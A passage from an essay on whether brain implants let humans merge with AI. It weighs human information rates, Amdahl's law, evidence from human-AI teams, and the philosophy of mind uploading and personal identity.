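|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

An eye can take in over 100 million times as much information per second as a typist uses. Each cone, a light-sensitive cell used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second.

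Zheng and Meister use the name "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people's inner lives are much richer than anything they can express in real time. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could match by telephone. Neuralink's record for cursor control, about 11 bits per second, is consistent with that prediction so far. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

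The figure of 10 bits per second is rough, as the table shows, and depends partly on how predictable researchers assume language to be. But even at 50 bits per second, a person would use only 0.005% of the million-bit-per-second connection that Musk has predicted.

### Does behaviour undercount thought?

Some neuroscientists think the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. He later co-wrote a reply titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) lists this reply among the objections.

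Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, puts a number on the body's movements. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines 14 major joints that can each take ten positions, and records them ten times per second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is the most such a record could contain. The true figure is lower because a walking person's joints move in a regular pattern. These signals are also probably of little use for merging with an AI, since an AI doesn't need help keeping its balance.

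A more serious objection is that a small output can result from a lot of thinking. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 20 moves conveys only 4.3 bits, or 0.007 bits per second, but that rate doesn't measure how much the player thought. Zheng and Meister mostly avoid this problem by using tasks in which people work as fast as they can. They also point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. That is good evidence against many conscious trains of thought running in parallel, but we can learn little from it about the unconscious work that brings a promising move to mind.

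Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that there may be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and treats its size as an open empirical question. An interface might be able to use this stream. For example, a radiologist's brain might react to a faint shadow that the radiologist does not consciously notice.

Brain activity includes words that a person considered and rejected, and actions they prepared and then cancelled. Jiang argues that decoding this activity is not the same as communicating with the person, who still has to select and confirm what they mean. More electrodes would therefore help a great deal at first, by reducing errors and effort, but less and less as confirmation became the slowest step.

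Even if Zheng and Meister's estimate is right, an implant may have to record many neurons in detail to recover one slow decision. Angle compares decoding with reading a number plate. The number takes only a few bytes to store, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it.

People can make valuable contributions even if they convey information slowly. A chemist who picks the best of 1,000 possible experiments conveys about 10 bits and might save a laboratory a year of work. This is a good reason to keep the chemist involved, but not to surgically implant a brain interface, because the chemist can easily convey 10 bits with a keyboard.

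### Bostrom's objections

Musk is mainly concerned with getting information out of the brain. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that implants would not help much with getting it in either. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them. A healthy person can therefore get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen, without the risks of surgery. Adding more data would do little unless the parts that interpret it, which include most of the brain, also became faster. A device that replaced all those parts would already be a human-level AI, so there would be no need to implant it.

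Bostrom also doubted that thoughts could be copied directly from one brain to another. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that each brain represents concepts in its own way. Computers can exchange files because engineers agreed on how to write them, but no shared standard determines which neurons represent the concept of a whale in each person's brain. People instead translate their thoughts into words, which is slow.

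Defenders of merger reply that the brain can learn to use a new channel, as it does when people learn to read or get used to a cochlear implant. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested this kind of learning in monkeys in a study published in 2014. The monkeys controlled a cursor with their brain activity, and the researchers then changed how the decoder translated that activity into movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new decoder relied on combinations of activity that their neurons already tended to produce, but did much worse if it required new combinations. Later experiments found that monkeys could learn some new combinations with several days of training.

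So learning may well overcome the lack of a common format, but it is less likely to overcome the speed limit. Most adults have practised reading since childhood and still take in only 28 to 45 bits per second. Jiang thinks stimulating the brain might speed up learning, but he doesn't think it could instantly install a skill such as playing the piano, which depends on the learner's own hands, muscles and senses. He leaves open whether an interface could ever write abstract knowledge into a brain.

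### The bottleneck sum

A person who works slowly can hold back even an extremely fast machine. Suppose a task would take a person one unit of time. In the merged system, the person still does a fraction h of the work at the old speed, and the machine does the rest s times faster. If neither can work while waiting for the other, the new time is h + (1 − h)/s, so

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. If the person does 5% of the work, the system can never be more than 20 times as fast as the person alone.

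| Person's share of the work | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An interface can save only the time a person spends communicating with the machine. Suppose a project would require 100 hours of human work, and the person does five hours of it and a machine does the rest at 100 times human speed, so the project takes 5.95 hours. If one of the person's five hours was spent typing and reading, a perfect implant would cut the total to 4.95 hours, making the project 1.2 times faster. If the machine could do the person's share as well, the project would take one hour, about a sixth of the original time.

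Doing several projects at once doesn't get around the limit. The machine can work on a second project while it waits for the person, but the person still has to spend five hours on each one. A much larger speed-up requires giving the person less to do.

In a University of Pennsylvania interview about connecting brains to devices, the interviewee describes an arrangement in which a surgeon points out a tumour and tells an AI system to remove it. The system handles the scalpel and the anaesthetic. The interviewee doubts that running everything through the person would work, because humans are bad at high-bandwidth input and output.

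The formula measures only speed. A slow person might still be worth waiting for if they made the result better.

### What human-AI teams show

People already work with AI through screens and keyboards, and these teams provide some evidence of what a person adds.

Chess used to be the favourite example of a successful partnership between people and computers. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of the two, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and which lines to explore. But chess programs have improved so much since then that a person who overrules one today usually chooses a worse move.

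In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can evidently tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI sometimes reject its correct answers. Human-AI teams also tended to do better at creating things such as text than at making decisions.

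These experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. But if the pattern still holds, it weakens the case for merging, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

Defenders of merging can reply that the people in these experiments were beginners at working with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the same body of research and argues that experiments should test how people learn, including from feedback. Someone with an implant would have years to learn when to trust the machine. That could make a real difference, but people can also learn this by using AI on a screen, and the AI may change faster than they can learn its weaknesses.

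Recent work in mathematics shows how quickly the human contribution can shrink. Alpöge has said he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

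People may still add value by guiding and checking the AI's work. A mathematician who chooses a promising approach could save the AI much wasted effort, and METR's staff found AI's own designs for new tests useless. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so people may keep a larger share of the work for longer in fields where a computer can't confirm the answer. Slow typing doesn't seem to have been the main limit on what people contributed in any of these cases.

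### Contributing goals instead of ability

A person who adds no ability could still decide what the system is for. Someone who asks an AI to develop a malaria vaccine rather than a more addictive game makes an important contribution, even if the AI does all the science. The person could also veto the AI's plans.

Neither requires a fast connection out of the brain. A person can approve or reject a plan with one bit, but understanding it takes much longer. A plan of 10,000 words contains about 60,000 bits, at six bits per word, so even someone reading at 45 bits per second needs about 22 minutes. If the AI produces such a plan every minute, the person will fall behind almost immediately. The AI could provide summaries, but the person would then depend on the AI to mention whatever they might object to.

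An interface that helped people understand plans faster would therefore give them more control than one that sent their orders faster. But Zheng and Meister's figures suggest there may not be much room for improvement.

Transmitting orders too quickly could even weaken consent, because an implant might act on a passing impulse before the person has decided anything. Jiang's standard is that people should want to express a message, be able to confirm it, and be willing to take responsibility for it. To meet this standard, an interface has to wait for the person to decide.

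Angle makes a different case for keeping people in control. He argues that someone with a robotic arm may want to move it themselves, even if an AI could do it more efficiently, because they lose agency when they hand over control. This is a very good reason to build better implants for people with paralysis, but it isn't evidence that their control would make the system more intelligent.

### A merger or an AI with a person attached

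We can also reverse the switch-off test for participating devices by imagining the person removed and asking what the machine can still do. If it solves the same problems equally well, the person was not doing any of the necessary thinking. The person might still own the machine or give it orders, just as a company's owner can direct engineers whose work they don't understand, but we wouldn't say that the owner and the engineers had become one mind.

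People have disagreed about how much humans would add to a merged system since Bostrom's book came out. In the discussion that follows *SRG 4*, one commenter proposed that teams of humans and ever better AI could become superintelligent, with no upper limit. Another replied that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The first largely agreed, but argued that the AI's abilities would not be used without human initiative and creativity. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2014. Today's agents can plan and carry out long tasks on their own, so humans increasingly contribute by choosing the task.

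In the reverse test, a device that had adapted to one person's brain for ten years might stop working without that person, much as half of a brain would without the other half. That would show that the two depended on each other, but not that the pair was better than an ordinary AI. The fair comparison is between the pair and the best machine that people could build without a human inside it.

By that standard, a system whose thinking is nearly all artificial is best described as an AI with a person attached. It would be human-level machine intelligence, but the AI would have reached that level by the engineered route. Merger is a separate route only while the person and the machine can do something together that neither can do alone and that the person could not do with the same AI on a screen, a condition that gets harder to meet every year as AI improves.

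### What would show a real gain

An experiment could test whether the human part adds anything by comparing four arrangements on the same difficult problems: the person alone, the AI alone, the person using the AI through a screen and voice, and the person using the same AI through an implant. If the implant arrangement beat only the person alone, the AI might account for all of the improvement. If it also beat the screen arrangement but not the AI alone, the implant would be a better way to communicate with the AI, but the person wouldn't have improved on the AI's own performance. The results would support merger only if the implant arrangement beat all three others after people had practised equally with the screen and the implant.

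*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a side-by-side test in which the mouse achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second and the Brainfingers interface only 0.3 to 0.5. Brainfingers is a headband, so the result is weak evidence about implants, but testing an implant and a mouse side by side would be much more informative than comparing an implant's record with a mouse score from another test.

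Researchers would also have to separate the person's contribution from the AI's. If someone thinks of five words and the AI expands them into an excellent page, most of the page came from the AI. As a control, researchers could secretly replace the person's brain signals with a recording from an earlier session on a different problem. If the answers were just as good, the live signals were contributing nothing.

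A simpler version could start with people who already have implants. Some of them, including Arbaugh, can speak normally, so they could give the same AI the same problems by implant and by dictation. If they could sustain several hundred bits per second through the implant, without an AI filling in the gaps, and confirm that the output was what they meant, that would be strong evidence that Zheng and Meister are wrong about the limit. It would matter even more if a person and the AI together found better solutions than the AI could find alone, whatever the speed.

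## Whether a scanned copy continues the person

A person who merges with a machine is alive when the process begins, whereas someone who chooses whole brain emulation has to die first. The preserved brain might then wait decades for a scanner. After the scan, only a file would be left of the person until somebody ran it.

The delay between scanning a brain and running the copy may not matter much by itself. Few people think that patients whose brain activity stops during deep-cooling surgery wake up as someone else. But their brains exist throughout, whereas an emulated person would have to survive a period with no brain at all. Operators could also run the file twice, and two people would then wake up, each remembering the same life and believing they had lived it.

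Whether the person survives depends first on whether the copy would be conscious. A conscious copy might still be a different person, as an identical twin is. Even then, the original might get most of what they wanted from survival.

### Would the copy be conscious?

A conscious being has experiences, such as the feeling of seeing red or being in pain. Functionalists think that whether a system has experiences, and which ones, depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. If they are right, an emulation that reproduced all the relevant causes and effects in a brain would have the same experiences as that brain.

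Chalmers (2014) defends this view in *Mind Uploading*. He admits that nobody knows how a computer could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either. Since no known difference explains why only neurons could, he thinks we should assume by default that both can. In his main positive argument, he imagines replacing neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job.

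Philosophers are far from agreeing. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only 33% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards it, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to copy out symbols in reply. His answers convince them that they are writing to a native speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle thought a computer running the same program would understand no more than the man does. In the 2020 survey, 67% of philosophers thought that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% thought that it does.

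Defenders of emulation might say that the example doesn't apply to them because a rulebook isn't much like a brain. Searle answered this objection by replacing the rulebook with a network of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and having the man open and close the valves in the right order. He thought there would still be no understanding, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not the power of neurons to produce a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

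Functionalists reply that the man only does the job of a computer chip, and that they expect the whole network, not the chip, to understand. Such a network is also very hard to judge by imagining it. If each of 170 trillion synapses needed attention once per second of brain activity, a man who turned one valve per second would take more than five million years to produce one second of thought. In answer to the point about the storm, Chalmers argues that simulation preserves some properties and loses others, since a simulated storm isn't wet but a simulated computer is a computer. The storm comparison works only if consciousness is lost in simulation as wetness is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

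The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a single whole. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this influence disappears if we treat the system as separate pieces. Neurons in the cortex influence one another in dense loops, which should make Φ high. In a conventional computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, so the hardware counts as many small systems with very little Φ each, whatever program is running. Tononi and his colleagues conclude that an emulation on such a computer would experience almost nothing, even if it behaved exactly like the original. A chip whose physical connections resembled the brain's might be conscious.

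If this is right, operators could end an emulated person's experiences by moving the emulation from brain-like chips to ordinary ones, without changing anything the person said. Critics also think the theory attributes consciousness to the wrong systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a system of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi replied that a large enough grid of such gates would be conscious. In a major test published in 2025, recordings from 256 people supported some of the theory's predictions and contradicted others. However, no experiment on people can show directly what happens in a computer.

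Another neuroscientist, Anil Seth, thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating their internal state, and that experience arises from this process. A neuron also has to keep itself alive, so a brain's software can't be cleanly separated from its hardware. On this view, simulating a neuron's metabolism would not produce experience, just as simulating a stomach would not digest food.

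Functionalists can reply that metabolism either changes how neurons fire or it doesn't. If it does, a sufficiently detailed emulation would include those changes. If it doesn't, it has no influence on what people say about their experiences. It would then be odd if the same words, produced in the same way, were true of a living person and false of the copy.

An accurate emulation would complain of pain because of the same internal process that makes a person complain. Its reports would therefore be much better evidence of feeling than those of language models, which learned to talk about feelings from people's writing. This weakens one reply open to Seth's supporters, that talk about feelings proves little because language models produce it too. But as Chalmers points out, nobody has a "consciousness meter", so the emulation's reports still wouldn't be proof.

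### One scan and two copies

Suppose a woman called Ana dies and technicians scan her preserved brain. They run the resulting file on one computer in Lisbon and another in Osaka. Both copies are accurate and conscious, and each remembers Ana's childhood and thinks that she is Ana. In a second version, a future scanner reads Ana's brain without harming it, so she is still alive and can talk to both copies.

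The psychological view of personal identity had the most support in the 2020 survey, at 44%. On the usual version, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them, and the earlier mental states cause the later ones. If the technicians ran only the Lisbon copy, it would be Ana. If they ran both copies, each would meet the conditions for being Ana, which is a contradiction because the copies are two different people. Philosophers usually avoid this by adding that the chain must not branch. Ana then survives as the Lisbon copy if nobody runs the Osaka one, but ceases to exist if both run.

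In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson shows that this rule is awkward when the original is still alive. When the first copy woke up, both it and the woman in the laboratory would be psychologically continuous with the earlier Ana, so neither would be her. A harmless scan would have ended Ana's life without her noticing. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians could be scanning his brain now. If so, he might cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with false memories of his life would finish it.

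Olson prefers a biological view, which 19% of philosophers in the survey supported. He thinks people are material things, most likely animals. A material thing can replace all its matter bit by bit, as living bodies do, but can't survive losing all of it at once. Someone could send a description of a shoe by telegraph, but not the shoe itself. Ana was also once an embryo, which can't be true of the computer in Lisbon. On this view, Ana is dead in the first version of the story and is the woman in the laboratory in the second, however many copies there are.

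The biological view gives clear answers about copies, but it has trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, most people would say that she went with it, although most of the animal stayed behind. Some philosophers therefore say that a person is a brain. Even on that view, neither copy would be Ana, because neither computer was ever a brain.

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person continues as whichever later candidate is most closely connected to them, provided that the connection is close enough. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose three members reach Istanbul and keep meeting. If all the others are dead, the three are the Vienna Circle. But if nine others are meeting in America, the Circle has continued there instead. On Nozick's view, if the woman in the laboratory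 is still alive, she is Ana, because she has both Ana's mind and Ana's body. If Ana's body is dead and the technicians run one copy, that copy is Ana. If they run two, neither is Ana, because both are equally close to her.

### The duplication argument

Critics of copying can use the two copies to argue that even a single copy would not be Ana:

1. The Lisbon copy and the Osaka copy are two different people.
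2. One person can't be identical to two different people. If Ana were the Lisbon copy and also the Osaka copy, the two copies would be the same person.
3. Both copies came from the same file in the same way, so nothing could make one of them Ana and not the other.
4. Therefore neither copy is Ana.
5. Whether the Lisbon copy is Ana can't depend on what happens in Osaka.
6. Therefore the Lisbon copy would not be Ana even if it were the only one.

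The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the principle behind step 5. Derek Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* illustrates it with a machine that destroys a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. If identity can't branch, and scientists on one of Jupiter's moons later build a second replica, the traveller on Mars ceases to exist when the second one wakes up, though the people around him notice nothing.

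Nozick and supporters of the no-branching rule have to reject step 5 and accept results like this. They can point out that other facts about people depend on distant events, such as a woman becoming a widow when her husband dies abroad. But becoming a widow doesn't end her life, and it is much harder to believe that an event in Osaka could end the life of a healthy person in Lisbon.

Michael Cerullo instead argues that a person can continue in more than one place at once. According to his theory, branching identity, consciousness continues in any copy that has at least half of the original's psychological structure. Ana therefore continues in Lisbon, in Osaka and in her original body if it is still alive. His main evidence comes from people who had the fibres between the two halves of their brain cut to treat epilepsy. In some tests, each half seems to have its own stream of consciousness.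 Since people can also survive with only one half, Cerullo sees no reason why a person shouldn't continue in both. Carboncopies defends the same theory against the common view that, when a scan leaves the original unharmed, the original stream stays in its own brain and a new one begins in the copy.

The evidence from split brains is disputed. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported two patients who could indicate where objects appeared anywhere in view, whichever hand they used to answer, which suggests that their consciousness had not divided. A bigger difficulty is that the Lisbon copy could be in agony while the Osaka copy felt fine, so they can't be one person in the usual sense. If branching identity means only that both streams of consciousness grew out of Ana's, many of its critics could accept it, but they would still ask whether Ana had survived.

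*Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* permits branching by distinguishing a type from its tokens. *Moby-Dick* is a type and each printed volume is a token, so two volumes can be the same book. Similarly, Ana might have one token in Lisbon and another in Osaka. Olson objects to the related idea that a person is a pattern of information, because people change and do things, such as falling asleep and waking up, while patterns, such as the words of *Moby-Dick*, don't.

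The philosopher David Lewis kept strict identity by counting people differently. On his account, there were always two people, who shared Ana's body until the copying, like two railway lines that share a track before they separate. This is consistent, but it makes the number of people who shared Ana's body in childhood depend on how many times technicians run her scan decades later.

### Does it matter if the copy is someone else?

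Parfit agrees that neither of Ana's copies would be Ana, but he thinks this would not be nearly as bad as death. He thinks that once we know that two people will wake up with her memories and character, and how that will come about, we know everything that will happen. Asking which of them is really Ana is like asking whether the French Socialist Party still existed after it split in two in 1881. His argument depends on people having no soul, or anything similar, that could go to only one copy.

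Parfit argues for this with a thought experiment about a transplant. People can survive with half a brain, so a patient would survive if surgeons moved half of their brain into a new body and destroyed the other half. If the surgeons instead moved both halves into different bodies, two people would wake up, and the patient couldn't be identical to both. But the patient's relation to each of them would be the same as if only that half had survived. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He concludes that what matters is psychological continuity with at least one future person.

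Ana's case is harder because no part of her brain survives, but Parfit thought that being destroyed and replicated was about as good as ordinary survival. Olson disagrees. He imagines kidnappers who copy you without harming you, then make you choose whether they torture you or the copy. If copying preserved what matters, a completely selfish person would have no preference. Olson would much rather they tortured the copy, and he suspects that most people would too.

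Parfit could reply that this reaction comes from a mistaken belief that identity is something deep. He can't easily reply that the original is still alive in Olson's test, while Ana is dead and has only the copies, because his own argument assumes that whether a relation contains what matters can't depend on who else exists. So if the copy lacks what matters when the original survives, it also lacks it when the original dies. Olson's test is therefore a serious objection, although Olson admits he might be wrong about what is in his own interest.

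The answer may also depend on what Ana wants. If she wants somebody to finish her research and look after her children as she would, a copy can do that whether or not it is her. It is less clear that a copy helps if she wants to look forward to waking up. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit admits that he would not look forward to his replica's life, but he suspects that this kind of anticipation has no good basis even in ordinary life. His defense of copying therefore depends partly on treating ordinary survival as less special than it seems.

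| View | One copy, Ana dead | Two copies, Ana dead | Two copies, Ana alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | The copy is Ana | Neither copy is Ana | Nobody is Ana |
| Biological view | Ana is dead | Ana is dead | The living woman is Ana |
| Closest continuer | The copy is Ana | Neither copy is Ana | The living woman is Ana |
| Branching identity | Ana continues in the copy | Ana continues in both | Ana continues in all three |
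| Parfit | Largely a question of words; the copy has what matters | Neither copy is Ana, but both have what matters | Neither copy is Ana, but both have what matters |

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gives one argument that scanning kills the person and another that it doesn't. The pessimistic argument needs only one copy, of a man called Dave:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the digital copy is not Dave.
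2. If the copy is not Dave when his brain survives, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
3. Therefore the copy is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain.

The first premise is plausible because the man with Dave's body would naturally keep Dave's house and friends. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat copying as a kind of division, like Parfit's transplant. Dave would then survive as both the man and the copy, without being strictly identical to either.

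The optimistic argument begins with slow replacement:

1. Dave would survive if surgeons replaced his brain with equivalent circuits, 1% per month, over 100 months.
2. If Dave would survive that, he would also survive if the whole replacement happened at once.
3. Therefore Dave would survive instant uploading.

To support the second premise, Chalmers imagines speeding the process up from years to hours, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to see at what speed the process would start to kill Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential. A ship is still the same ship after its owners replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

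This reply seems even stronger against the scanning methods that people are developing. Even in a very fast replacement, each new part takes over from an old one in a working brain, whereas in a scan of a preserved brain, the old parts stop working before any new part starts, perhaps decades before. So someone could accept that Dave survives even a one-second replacement and still doubt that Ana survives.

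Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before choosing a destructive upload. Most philosophers are more pessimistic. The 2020 survey asked about "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" and, separately, about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter. PhilPapers gives these results:

| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Number who answered |
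|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.46% | 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter | 35.24% | 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |

(The first two columns include people who leaned towards an answer. Rows add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one.)

A teletransporter could make two copies as easily as a computer could, so the duplication argument applies equally to both. The extra 14 points for "death" on the uploading question therefore probably come mostly from doubts that a digital copy would be conscious or that a person could stop being biological. The comparison is rough because fewer philosophers answered the uploading question. That question also leaves open whether the replacement is gradual or sudden, and Chalmers, for one, is much more confident about surviving a gradual replacement.

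### Imperfect copies

So far Ana's copies have been perfect, but a real scan would lose something. The copy might remember most of Ana's life but be more impatient than she was and no longer love music.

Parfit describes a range of cases in which it is hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the original person survives. At one end, surgeons replace none of a person's cells. Further along, they replace more and more cells, and the new cells resemble the old ones less and less. At the far end, they destroy the whole body and build a replica of Greta Garbo. The person at the near end is clearly the original, and the one at the far end clearly isn't. If every case in between had a definite answer, there would have to be a point at which changing a few more cells turned one person into another. Nobody could discover that point, because the people just on either side of it would say almost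 the same things.

Parfit concludes that in some of these cases it is neither true nor false that the person survives. But what matters in survival can decline gradually. He distinguishes psychological connectedness, or direct links such as remembering an experience, from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he suggests that connectedness is strong if it includes at least half as many direct links as an ordinary person keeps from one day to the next.

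Suppose Ana's copy keeps 80% of those links, and every later transfer to a new kind of computer also keeps a random 80% of what is left. After n transfers, counting the first scan, the share of Ana's original links is

0.8ⁿ

This gives 80%, 64%, 51% and then 41%. Every version is strongly connected to the one before, so the chain from Ana is unbroken. But the fourth version is not strongly connected to Ana herself. She might reasonably care less about the fourth version than about the first, even if both count as her on the psychological view.

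Behavioural imitation can also produce an imperfect copy. Chalmers considers rebuilding someone from writings, recordings and other people's memories of them, and thinks a superintelligent AI might get quite close to the original. But even a correct guess about Ana's childhood isn't a memory, because her experience didn't cause it. The copy's connection to Ana weakens as more of it is invented.

These losses need not make the copy less intelligent, as long as it can still learn. Its intelligence also doesn't depend on whether it is conscious or is the same person as Ana. Chalmers notes that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might tell us whether it is intelligent but not whether it has any experiences. If the Lisbon copy can do a chemist's intellectual work, it is human-level machine intelligence, even if Olson is right that Ana is dead and Seth is right that the copy feels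 nothing. Identity and consciousness do matter when Ana decides whether to have the scan, and when the operators in Osaka decide whether they may delete their copy.

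## Whether a merged or gradually replaced person stays the same

For someone like Ana, merging with a machine seems safer than being scanned, because her brain never stops working and nobody makes a copy of her. If she gets an implant, the woman who wakes up after the operation has Ana's body and memories and nearly all of her brain. But a long series of small steps might end with someone who isn't Ana, since by the last step of gradual replacement she has no more of her original brain than the copy in Lisbon.

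### When a device becomes part of a person

Some philosophers think that people already merge with their tools. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant turned the shape inside the player's head, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

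Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. We would say that Inga knew where the museum was even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. He nearly always consults it, can do so easily and trusts what he finds. He also wrote each entry because he believed it at the time, although they are less sure that this is necessary.

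*The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook for his memory, and concludes that Otto himself extends into the notebook. On this view, adding a new device doesn't turn a person into someone else, because people have always grown to include the things they think with. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI and argues that it is our "basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems.

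However, Otto's case applies less well to an AI. His notebook contains only what he has already accepted, whereas an AI produces answers its user has never considered, and a sensible user checks them. If Ana accepted an implanted AI's answers without checking them, the device would work more like her own memory and be more fully part of her, but she would have less say in what she believed.

### Could merging end the person?

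The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks it could. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines someone who adds a chip to improve their memory, then years later another to connect to the internet, and keeps going. She asks at what point they would stop being themselves. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, develop the problem with an imaginary product called Merge, which enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Their argument is roughly:

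1. People have essential properties, which they can't lose without ceasing to exist.
2. Philosophers disagree about what these are. They might include having the same brain, the same soul, or an unbroken chain of memories and character.
3. Merge replaces the brain and could drastically change memories and character.
4. So, for all the customer knows, buying Merge is suicide.

The customer might never find out, since whoever existed afterward would remember buying Merge and might feel fine. In an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider adds that if chips can't support consciousness, replacing the wrong part of the brain would leave a "zombie" that behaved like the person but felt nothing.

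This argument is about risk, which depends on how much of the brain the device replaces. A memory chip that works alongside a healthy brain replaces none of it. TNW (2019) reports that Schneider doesn't expect a few chips to do serious harm but finds any limit arbitrary, whether 15% of the brain or 75%.

Supporters of the psychological view can reasonably reply that if Merge moved Ana's mental functions evenly over five years, it would move about 0.05% of them per day, so unless something went wrong, each day's Ana would be strongly connected to the previous day's. People also survive much more sudden changes. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, point out that when surgeons remove half of someone's brain to treat epilepsy, doctors and relatives say the patient survived. But this reply works only if the psychological view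 is right. If Ana needs her living brain to survive, Merge ends her life however slowly it works.

Many supporters of merging go further and say the mind is software, so it doesn't matter what hardware runs it. Turner and Schneider object that programs are abstract and minds are not, much as Olson objects to the idea that people are patterns. Supporters can answer that they mean a running program, which is a physical process and can cause things to happen. This answer supports the claim that a person survives merging more than the claim that a person survives scanning. If Ana is a particular running process, she might survive a move from neurons to chips that never interrupts that process. It is less clear that she would survive if the process ended and someone later started another one from a file.

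In *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, Coseru (2024) replies to Schneider that living things are processes that persist by changing, so identity and change are compatible. But he doubts that machines, which depend on factories and power grids, could reproduce a living body's ability to organise and maintain itself. His view gives some reason to think that Ana would survive a change of character, but also to doubt that she could survive as a machine.

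Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancements over devices that replace brain tissue. Their advice would still allow many implants but would rule out gradual replacement.

### What gradual replacement requires

In Moravec's story, a surgeon replaces a brain layer by layer while the patient is awake. Most philosophers imagine replacing one neuron at a time. Each artificial neuron would have to respond to its inputs as the original did. It would also have to change with experience as the original would have, or the patient would gradually lose the ability to learn. So engineers would need the same knowledge of neurons and synapses as for an emulation. They would also have to insert the parts into a living brain and connect them without disturbing neighbouring cells.

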